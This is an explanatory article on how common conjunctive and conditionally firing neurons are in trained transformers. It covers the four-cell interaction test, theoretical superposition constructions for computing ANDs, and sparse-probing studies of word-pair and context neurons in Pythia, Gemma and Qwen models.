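# How common conjunctive and conditionally firing neurons are in trained transformers

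## What neurons are and what it means to fire for a conjunction

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. About two thirds of its parameters are typically in feed-forward layers, and a neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer. Some neurons fire, meaning they produce a large output, whenever the text has one recognisable property, such as being in French. Conjunctive and conditional neurons need more than one property. For example, they may respond to a word only when a particular word comes before it, or to a keyword only in one programming language. How common they are matters for interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, because a researcher who lists only one of a neuron's conditions will predict firing in many places where the neuron does not fire. No study appears to have counted these neurons directly. The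 nearest published figures measure other things, such as how many neurons respond to a few fixed phrases or how many have one main meaning, so interpreting them requires some care over definitions.

### From tokens to neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector. The running total is called the residual stream, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* as a communication channel between layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on each position separately. A neuron in a feed-forward layer can therefore react to "security"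 after "social" only if an earlier attention layer has brought information about "social" to the position of "security".

A single neuron does two things. It reads the residual stream and produces one number, its activation:

activation = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the residual-stream vector at the current position, w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is a nonlinear function. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many models use smoother variants. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a push in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on context. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' pushes, plus a constant.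 Gurnee and colleagues studied the open Pythia models, the smallest of which has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has about 524,000 neurons.

Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two values computed from x. Their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so some researchers describe the positive and negative activations separately, as two neuron poles.

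One reason to study single neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them is that the function σ acts on each neuron's number separately. This makes the individual neurons special directions in a way that no direction in the residual stream is. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it more likely, but not certain, that a single neuron means something by itself.

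### Features

For counting purposes, a feature is a property of the input that a person could recognise and a model could represent, such as "this text is French". Gurnee and colleagues use the word in nearly this way. Barez and colleagues instead reserve it for the structure inside the model that corresponds to a concept, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects called features, including neurons, directions in activation space and nodes of a circuit. Defining a feature as a property of the input is more practical here because anyone can check whether a text is French without examining the model.

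A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation alters the model's behaviour for each of the concepts. Most counts based on activating text do not include this test.

Superposition is one hypothesis about why we observe polysemantic neurons, though the terms "superposition" and "polysemanticity" are often confused. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, goes further and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic examples of superposition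 in image models were misreadings.

### Four patterns that look alike

Suppose the twenty passages that activate a neuron most strongly all contain the phrase "social security". The neuron could still be any of at least four kinds.

A neuron is conjunctive if it fires when two or more separately definable features are present together, and fires little or not at all when only one is present. For example, a conjunctive neuron for "social security" activates strongly on "security" in that phrase, but barely on "security" in "airport security" or on "studies" in "social studies". If a few fixed sequences of tokens account for almost all of a conjunctive neuron's firing, it is also an n-gram detector, where n is the number of tokens in the sequence.

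A polysemantic neuron would need only one of several unrelated things to be present, and the twenty passages may not have included the others. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model that fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and also on the phrase "International Coven", among many other sequences. A plot from 300 million tokens of text already showed a wide assortment of these sequences. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest examples were of another kind, the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". This neuron is both polysemantic and conjunctive, because it responds to any one of several unrelated phrases and each phrase is a combination of tokens. Sorting neurons into "one meaning" and "several meanings" therefore doesn't show which ones are conjunctive.

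A conditional neuron's response to one feature depends on a second condition, usually the surrounding context. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that fires on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. This comparison doesn't show that the neuron responds to "return" in particular, because it leaves out the other words in Go code. The neuron is one of their context neurons, which fire on most tokens of one kind of text. If it fires just as strongly on every other Go token, "Go code" describes it fully without the keyword.

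A narrow neuron is one that fires on a very small share of text, whatever the reason. Cammarata describes one that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to voyages and steam engines. Rare firing is weak evidence that a neuron detects a conjunction. If two independent features each appear on 1% of tokens, a neuron that requires both will fire on 0.01% of them, but so will a neuron that detects a single name appearing on 0.01% of tokens.

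### The four-cell test

Telling these apart requires the neuron's response in four situations: both features present, only A, only B, and neither. For example, suppose the neuron is a ReLU, A and B are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the residual stream represents each by its own direction. Then w·x reduces to the sum of the weights on whichever features are present. Barez and colleagues regard this kind of linear representation as a useful approximation, not a law.

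If a neuron gives two features a weight of 1 each and has a bias of −1.5, it outputs 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when both are present. With only one feature, the sum is 1 − 1.5, which is negative, so the output is 0 and the neuron acts as an AND. With a bias of −0.5, it outputs 1.5 for both features, 0.5 for either alone, and 0 for neither. This is a soft OR, because one feature is enough to make the neuron fire and a second makes the response stronger. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) makes the same point about real feed-forward neurons, where a more negative bias turns an OR into an AND.

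A common way to measure whether two features combine is the interaction, which is what the pair contributes beyond the sum of the two separate contributions:

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither

The interaction is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5 for the AND neuron and 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for the soft OR neuron. The interactions are equal even though the soft OR neuron fires when only one input is present and the AND neuron does not.

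| Weight on A | Weight on B | Bias | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Other biases produce the same kind of tie. As the bias falls from 0 to −1, the interaction rises from 0 to 1, and as the bias falls further to −2, the interaction returns to 0. Every value in between therefore occurs twice, once for a soft OR and once for an AND. The response to a single feature distinguishes the two, since it is zero for the AND and, in this example, a third of the response to both features for the soft OR. Some cases are intermediate. With a bias of −0.9, a single feature produces about 9% of the full response, and the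 researcher has to decide whether that counts as "little or not at all".

In the last two rows of the table, one neuron has no weight on A and the other has a negative weight on B. The first is a pure context neuron. If A is the keyword "return" and B is Go code, it fires on "return" in Go and not on "return" elsewhere, as a conditional neuron should, but its interaction is zero. The second fires for A unless B is present. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in many of their code neurons, which do not fire inside code comments. Because B suppresses the response, a search for positive interactions would miss this kind of neuron.

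An OR can also give a negative interaction if its output is the same for one feature as for two. For example, an output of 1 for either feature or both, and 0 for neither, gives an interaction of −1. A single ReLU neuron with two positive weights cannot produce this, because ReLU only bends upwards. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with present and absent inputs exchanged and the sign reversed.

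With more than two features, the same alternating sum runs over every subset of them, as in the definition used in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024). Three features need eight cells and four need sixteen. A neuron can also fall between AND and OR in more ways. In *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021), the bias sets how many of the positively weighted inputs must be active. A neuron that needs three of five such inputs fires for any of ten different trios, and neither "and" nor "or" describes it well.

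In real models, whether a neuron looks conjunctive depends partly on the threshold for firing. The soft OR with bias −0.5 outputs 0.5 for one feature and 1.5 for both, so it looks conjunctive if a researcher records only activations above 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) scored units in tests on Gemma 3 4B by how distinguishable their activating texts are. Neurons did about as well as units from a trained dictionary of features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the full range. A list of top examples is therefore likely to make neurons look more selective than they are, and perhaps more conjunctive.

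A neuron can also pass the test without doing the combining itself. An earlier layer may already have written a single direction for "social security" into the residual stream. A later neuron with one large weight on that direction will then respond to both words together but to neither alone. The four cells therefore show what a neuron fires for, but not where in the network the model computed the conjunction. Finding that out requires examining the weights or intervening on the model.

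### One feature or two?

The researcher has to choose A and B before applying the test. "Social security" is two tokens, and a neuron for the phrase is conjunctive if the researcher's list of features consists of single words, but monosemantic if the list includes government programmes as features. Neither classification is wrong. Token boundaries don't settle the choice, because they depend on quirks of spacing. Gurnee and colleagues note that "Harvard" is one token after a space and otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard", so a neuron for the university would detect a single token in some sentences and a two-token sequence in others.

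The same freedom applies to calling a neuron polysemantic. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, accept that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one takes to be a single concept. It can also depend on whether one describes the neuron by its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that has two unrelated meanings by its inputs but one by its output: it adds "John" to the output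 both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the text asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

Counts of interpretable neurons can differ widely even for the same model. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons. Chance accounts for perhaps four percentage points either way in a sample of that size, too little to explain the difference. Cammarata credits better tools. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Both could be right, and the published figures do not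 separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the definition.

A long list of features lowers the count of conjunctive neurons because it treats some combinations as single features, and a short list raises it. Two people can expect to agree on a count only if they fix the same list before they look at the neurons. Even a shared list may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues allow that a model may use concepts people have no word for, and a neuron that combines two of these would not be counted.

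### A share of what?

The share of conjunctive neurons also depends on which neurons are included in the total. Suppose a model has 24 layers of 1,000 neurons each, and one layer contains 60 conjunctive neurons while the others contain none. If 400 neurons in that layer never fire on the test text, the share is 10% of the layer's live neurons, 6% of the layer, and 0.25% of the model. The number of live neurons also depends on the amount of text, because a neuron that requires a rare pair of words will look dead in a small sample.

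Some studies count neuron poles instead of neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. If every neuron has two poles, the share of neurons with one main function at each pole could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Those neurons may still have two different functions, one at each pole.

Counting by activations instead of by units can shift the result much further. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are trained sparse substitutes for a feed-forward layer, and identified the units that closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, these made up 5.9% of the units but 57.9% of the activations, because they fire more than ten times as often as the rest. Conjunctive neurons would probably show the opposite pattern. They have fewer occasions to fire because two conditions must be met, so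 they could be a sizeable part of a layer and still account for little of its activity on ordinary text.

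## What theory predicts about where conjunctions are computed

A single ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes an exact AND. A network that gave every useful conjunction its own neuron would need as many of these neurons as there are conjunctions. Just 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, while the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 131,072 neurons, with 8,192 in each layer. A model doesn't need every pair, but even the useful ones may outnumber its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues think that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million), and a person's full name takes at least two tokens.

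Theorists have found several ways for a network to distribute the computation of conjunctions across neurons. Depending on which one the network uses, a researcher examining single neurons could find that nearly all of them are conjunctive or that none are.

### Sharing neurons between bigrams

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. Exactly one bigram ends at any given token, so "social security" and "prime factors" can never be present at the same position. Features that share neurons can interfere in two ways, which Gurnee and colleagues call alternating and simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model must avoid mistaking it for another. In simultaneous interference, both are present and their signals add up. Because two bigrams are never present at the same position, they cause only alternating interference, which a threshold handles fairly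 easily.

Suppose a layer has 99 neurons and each bigram activates three of them. One can choose 1,617 such trios so that no two share more than one neuron. When "social security" is present, the activations of its three neurons sum to 3, and any other bigram on the list contributes at most 1 to that sum. A later layer can apply a threshold of 2 to recover the phrase. The 99 neurons can therefore distinguish 1,617 bigrams, although each neuron responds to 49 of them. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar real case. Three neurons in one layer all fire on "social security" and on many other sequences, and the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data.

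The example is too generous because a real neuron cannot respond to an arbitrary set of 49 bigrams. If the contributions of the two words simply add, a neuron that fires on both "social security" and "prime factors" must also fire on "social factors" or "prime security". These crossed phrases contain the same four words, so their inputs have the same total as those of the original two phrases, and at least one must exceed the threshold. "Prime security" is too rare to matter much, but "social factors" is common enough to matter. The other neurons in the trio have to rule out such false matches, so the real capacity is probably lower than 1,617.

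### Why sharing calls for large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues use a simplified case to work out what weights to expect. Suppose n mutually exclusive features share two dimensions of the residual stream, and each has a ReLU neuron that must detect it. Place the features at equal distances around a circle of radius α, and give each neuron input weights that match its own feature's position. A neuron then receives α² from its own feature and α² cos(2π/n) from either neighbour. For it to output 1 for its own feature and 0 for a neighbour, the bias b must satisfy

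α² + b = 1

α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)), and the bias is then 1 − α².

| Features sharing two dimensions | Length of the input weights (α) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

As more features are added to the circle, neighbouring features become harder to tell apart. The weights must grow to turn a small difference into a difference of 1, and the bias must cancel the large input that neighbours share. For large n, the weights grow in proportion to n and the bias in proportion to n².

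Gurnee and colleagues did find this pattern in Pythia's early layers, but it is suggestive, not conclusive. The construction has one neuron per feature, so it describes crowding in the residual stream, not among neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expect something similar when neurons are scarce, but they acknowledge that other causes could produce the same weights. The features on the circle could also be single tokens, so the pattern does not show that a neuron detects conjunctions.

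Sparse features give a separate reason to expect negative biases in neurons that compute an AND. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions a stored vector needs if a threshold unit for each pair is to read its AND correctly. With weights of 1, the threshold must lie between 1 and 2. When few features are present at once, pairs with one member present far outnumber pairs with both, so moving the threshold from 1.5 towards 2 reduces the required dimensions, by a factor of four in the limit. Their model gives every pair its own unit, so it doesn't reduce the number of neurons.

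### Computing all pairs at once

Most features are not mutually exclusive. A text can be in French, concern law and contain a quotation. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) ask how many neurons a layer needs to make the AND of every pair of features available. They assume that each of m features is present or absent and at most s are present at once, where s stays fixed as m grows. An AND counts as available if some weighted sum of the neurons' activations is within a small error ε of its correct value on every allowed input.

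In this construction, each neuron reads each feature with a small probability, giving it weight 1, and otherwise ignores it. The bias is −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of the features it reads are present. To find out whether A and B are both present, one averages the neurons that read both. If both features are present, all of these neurons fire. If A is present but B is not, one of them fires only if it also reads some third feature that is present. This is uncommon because few features are present at once, and averaging makes its effect small.

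The number of neurons this requires grows as log⁸ m / ε² when each feature has its own input. Going from 1,000 features to a million multiplies the number of pairs by about a million, but this bound by only 2⁸ = 256. If the features already overlap in the residual stream, which is more realistic, the layer needs about √m / ε² neurons, times logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the larger rate of m^(2/3), which applies to deep networks that correct errors between layers.

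These formulas describe growth and are a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. For 1,000 features it is about 97 million, nearly 200 times as many neurons as one per pair. Ignoring constants, sharing neurons between pairs saves neurons only above about 100,000 features. Hänni and colleagues also say it remains open whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are as sparse as the proof requires.

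A neuron in this construction that reads 40 features responds to any of their 780 pairs. In the four-cell test, with no other features present, it would behave as a perfect AND for every pair. On ordinary text it would look much less selective for a given pair, A and B, because it fires when A appears together with any of the other 39 features, not only B.

Sharing also has a limit. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that an architecture whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, given a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. They also give a construction that comes close to this bound. For 499,500 ANDs, √m′ is about 707, before logarithmic factors and constants. The smaller count for computing all pairs is consistent with the bound, because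 the bound comes from the information needed to specify which ANDs to compute and in what order, and "all pairs" is a single fixed task.

In Adler and Shavit's construction, a feature's wiring depends on how many ANDs it takes part in. Two features that appear in few ANDs both connect to a set of neurons chosen for their particular conjunction, while a feature that appears in many ANDs gets its own set of neurons, as in the random wiring above. If real models do something similar, neurons for a word that matters in only a few phrases would respond to a short list of combinations, and neurons for a widely used feature, such as "this is Python code", would respond to a much longer list.

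### ANDs without conjunctive neurons

A layer can make ANDs available even if none of its neurons is conjunctive. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and zero biases does this for all pairs of features. The AND of A and B appears only in a weighted sum, which adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. With a zero bias, any neuron that has a positive weight on A fires for A alone. ReLU(a + b) is never larger than ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), so when no other features are present, every neuron's interaction is zero or negative.

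Training can produce a similar arrangement. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to output the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at a time. Every neuron ended up connected to every input with one of two weights. In a representative case, about three quarters of the weights were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The outputs below leave out all other inputs and use Newgas's illustrative bias of 0.05.

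| Weights on A and B | Share of neurons | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 56% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Positive on A, negative on B | 19% | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Negative on A, positive on B | 19% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Both negative | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

None of these neurons is conjunctive, and the only ones with a positive interaction fire when both features are absent. Even so, adding the average outputs of the two same-sign groups, subtracting those of the two mixed groups and multiplying by 4 gives exactly 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Newgas found this kind of solution even in networks with enough neurons for each pair of features to have its own. But when inputs were less sparse, with ten or more of the 100 on, training began to favour cruder solutions that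 did not really compute ANDs.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) obtained neurons that look more conjunctive by training a network to compute only a few ANDs. The network had 16 inputs and 16 neurons, and was trained to detect whether both inputs were present in any of eight specific pairs. Each pair activated its own set of neurons, six in one case, and these sets overlapped. The neurons in them had negative biases, and one neuron responded to four of the eight pairs. Other neurons fired when one member of a pair was present without its partner, and lowered the output. Eight neurons would have been enough for one per pair, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain the sharing. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds shared solutions because there are many more of them than solutions without sharing.

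In larger tests by the same group, almost all the neurons that pushed the output up had negative biases when the list of ANDs was short. Once the list reached about 15 to 20 ANDs, more and more of these neurons had positive biases. A negative bias is therefore not a reliable sign that a neuron helps compute ANDs.

A language model presumably needs only a small fraction of all possible pairs, so this task is a closer match than Newgas's, though both tasks are tiny and neither involves text. The result for random weights also complicates any search for ANDs in a real model because, as Shi and colleagues note, a researcher may be able to read an AND from a layer's activations even though nothing later in the model uses it.

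### Computed or inherited

When a neuron fires only for a conjunction, an earlier layer may have computed that conjunction, rather than the neuron itself. The earlier layer can be an attention layer or a feed-forward one. For example, an attention head that attends to "social" only when the current token is "security" outputs a signal that already depends on both words.

Suppose an earlier layer has written a signal C that is 1 exactly when A and B are both present. A neuron that computes the conjunction, ReLU(A + B − 1), and one that inherits it, ReLU(C), then produce the same output on every text. An intervention just before the neuron's layer could distinguish them. For example, if A is "social" and B is "security", adding the direction for "social" at the word "security" in "airport security" should make the first neuron fire but not the second.

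Finding a direction for the conjunction in an earlier layer doesn't prove that the neuron inherited the conjunction from that layer. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model that represents "red" and "triangle" separately. A linear probe, which is a trained weighted sum with a threshold, can appear to find a "red triangle" feature in this model. If each signal is 0 or 1, their sum is 2 for red triangles and at most 1 for everything else, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them even though the model has never combined the two signals.

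Inheritance can inflate a count of conjunctive neurons. If one neuron computes a conjunction and ten later ones read it, all eleven look conjunctive from their activations, though only the first computes the conjunction. Inheritance can also mislead researchers about which layer computes a conjunction. Many polysemantic neurons in layer 2 might jointly write a direction for "social security" that a single neuron in layer 10 reads. Only the layer 10 neuron would look like a clean detector, but it comes eight layers after the computation.

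### What each scheme predicts for single neurons

| Scheme | What activates one neuron | Response to one feature alone | Conjunctive neurons in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per conjunction | One combination | None | One for each conjunction |
| Shared bigram neurons | Many unrelated bigrams, including some crossed ones | Little or none | Fewer than the conjunctions, and polysemantic |
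| Random wiring with a bias of −1 | Any two of the features it reads | None, unless another of those features is present | Nearly all neurons, each for many pairs |
| Dense or random weights | Many single features | Often strong | Few or none |
| Inherited conjunction | One combination | None | As many as there are neurons reading it |

Hänni and colleagues expect that a network that relies heavily on superposition will have few features confined to one neuron or a handful. The three neurons for "social security" seem to fit the bigram scheme better, at least for common phrases in early layers. Those three were enough to separate the phrase from other text, but Gurnee and colleagues think the model may use many more to keep interference low.

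## Sparse probing for word pairs and contexts

The three "social security" neurons come from a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to particular features. They tested more than 100 features in ten collections: human languages, programming languages, document sources, parts of speech, grammatical relations, word forms such as tense, the spelling of tokens, LaTeX markup, facts about people, and 21 compound words. The Pythia models are now old and small, and they have no gated neurons. But other researchers have since repeated parts of the work on newer models, and the test for compound words is close to the four-cell test.

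### How a k-sparse probe works

An ordinary linear probe predicts a feature of the text from a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations in a layer. Its success shows that the layer contains information about the feature, but not which neurons matter. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons. With k = 1, training the probe amounts to choosing one neuron and a threshold.

Trying every set of neurons quickly becomes impractical. The 8,192 neurons in one layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model form about 34 million pairs and 92 billion trios. The simplest shortcut is to score each neuron separately by how much its average activation differs between when the feature is present and when it is absent, then train the probe on the k neurons with the largest differences.

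The usual measures of a probe's success are precision, recall and F1:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real occurrences

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 passages contain a phrase, and a probe flags 250 passages, of which 190 contain it. Its precision is 76%, its recall is 95%, and its F1 is 0.84. A useless probe that flags every passage has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

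Gurnee and colleagues compared the simple shortcut with more elaborate methods, including a search for the provably best set of neurons. With one neuron, the shortcut and the search both reached an average F1 of 0.83. With eight, the shortcut reached 0.89 and the search 0.90, so the choice of method matters little to the score, though the search took about 180 times as long. Choosing neurons at random gave 0.57 with one neuron and 0.76 with eight, so a middling score is weak evidence that a neuron has much to do with the feature.

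### Word pairs

Gurnee and colleagues chose the 21 compound words from the thousand most common two-word sequences in a large test set. They dropped pairs in which one word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, then hand-picked pairs that mean something different from their separate words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "living room". For each pair, they collected up to 2,000 short passages that end with the pair, 4,000 that end with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end with its second word preceded by a different word. The probes used activations at the last token.

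These passages fill three of the four cells, so a neuron that fires whenever "security" appears would do badly. The probe's data doesn't include the fourth cell, text with neither word.

Many single neurons separated a pair from its near misses almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues then tested the same neurons on a much wider range of text, which in effect covered the case missing from the probing data, and found that they fired on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. One of these is the neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which would have been labeled a "prime factors" neuron based on its probe score alone.

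No threshold on a single neuron can separate "social security" from all other sequences, because some of them activate the neuron more strongly. Summing the activations of the three neurons works because those sequences rarely activate all three strongly. Suppose "social security" produces activations of 3, 3 and 3, and another phrase produces 5, 1 and 0. The first neuron is more active for the other phrase, but "social security" has the higher sum, 9 against 6. Gurnee and colleagues give examples for all 21 pairs from layers 1 to 3 of the 1-billion-parameter model.

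In logical terms, each of these neurons computes an OR of many ANDs:

("social" AND "security") OR (another first word AND its second word) OR …

Counting only neurons with a short list of triggers would leave out such a neuron, even though its many triggers are themselves conjunctions. Counting detected phrases would include the same neuron many times. The evidence that the other triggers are true ANDs is also weaker than for the 21 pairs, since only those pairs had a systematic set of near misses.

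Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons detect word pairs better than arbitrary directions in the layer's activations. In layers 1 to 4 of the 1-billion-parameter model, they compared the best 50 neurons for each pair with the best 50 random mixtures of neurons, and the neurons scored higher. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but all 50 had high F1 scores. Fifty neurons are 0.6% of a layer. It would be a mistake to multiply this share by the number of pairs a model knows, because the same neuron can be among the best 50 for many pairs, and because telling "social security" from "social studies" is much easier than telling it from all other text.

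A larger test on newer models supports the main finding. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 bigrams from web text and probed the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, which both have gated neurons. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the bigram scores higher than a randomly chosen near miss, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

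| Model | One neuron, average AUC by layer | Eight neurons, average AUC by layer | Best neuron's top example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.85–0.89 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.0% of pairs |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.6% of pairs |

The last column shows how often the chosen neuron's strongest activation on general web text came from the pair it was supposed to detect. This happened for essentially no pairs in Gemma and about nine out of 1,500 in Qwen. The features of a transcoder trained on Gemma passed the same check for 75.6% of pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn, based on this result, that a probe can score well even when the neuron doesn't represent the concept.

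These figures are strong evidence against a dedicated neuron for each common bigram in the early layers of these two models, but much weaker evidence against conjunctive neurons in general. If a neuron responded about equally to 50 phrases, each phrase would have only a 2% chance of supplying the top example. We would expect a rate near zero if each neuron responds to hundreds of phrases, but also if the chosen neurons respond to something broader that merely correlates with the pair, so checking top examples can't distinguish these two cases.

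The two sets of pairs also differ in how strongly one word predicts the other, which could affect the results. Gurnee and colleagues excluded pairs in which one word strongly predicts the other, while Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the pairs whose words occur together most often relative to chance. A neuron may need less information about the first word to do well on Shabalin and Piotrowski's pairs.

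### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues expected to find neurons dedicated to a single context feature, such as whether a text is in French. Knowing the language or type of a document helps with nearly every prediction, so interference from other features would make many predictions worse. They probed for nine human languages, nine programming languages and nine document sources, using each neuron's average activation over a whole passage.

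A neuron that fires on all French text and one that fires only on French nouns can both have a higher average activation on French passages, but only the second requires a conjunction of two features. To tell such neurons apart, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations of the best neurons on every token. Some neurons fired on nearly all tokens in French, in Go code or in US patent documents, and on little else. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, so its feature may be closer to "associated with France" than to "in French".

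Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron that fires on "return" only in Go code at this stage. For each token, they compared the neuron's average activation in different programming languages, then listed the tokens with the largest differences. They suggest that one role of such neurons is to resolve ambiguous tokens, such as "Die", which can be an English verb or a German article. But a model doesn't need a conjunctive neuron to represent "Die in German", because a later layer can add a general German neuron's signal to the token's. Context neurons may therefore supply one of the conditions for a conjunction that other neurons compute.

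To test whether the model uses these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ablated them one at a time, fixing each neuron's activation at zero on all text. They then recorded the change in loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In both models, the loss on text outside the neuron's context barely changed.

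The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons, as one would expect if a neuron's importance were proportional to its share of the network. But two measurements can't establish this, and they may not involve the same kind of text. The language neurons that Gurnee and colleagues show come from the smallest model, while the neurons for document sources, such as patents, come from the largest.

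Newer studies report broadly similar results. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports larger increases in perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from the same kind of intervention in smaller models, and suggests that these models may concentrate language identity in fewer neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes a search for neurons specific to English and to each of 11 programming languages. In CodeLlama 7B, switching off the neurons for a programming language had little effect on perplexity. English was the only language whose neurons clearly mattered more for text in that language than for other text. A neuron like the Go neuron can therefore be highly selective even if the model barely depends on it.

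### Composition and superposition

Suppose a probe with one neuron detects a feature poorly, but a probe with three neurons detects it well. This could be superposition, with the feature spread over polysemantic neurons. It could also be composition, where each neuron has its own clear meaning and the researcher's feature is a combination of them.

Gurnee and colleagues give two examples of features that a probe may need several neurons to detect. The first is being an athlete, which may be a union of separate neurons for football players, baseball players and so on. A researcher can recognise this case because only one of the neurons fires for any given athlete. The second is being a living female soccer player, which may be an intersection of three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. All three would fire together, but they would also do so in superposition,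 so joint firing doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Gurnee and colleagues did find individual neurons in the 6.9-billion-parameter model that track a person's gender and whether the person is alive, which makes an intersection plausible.

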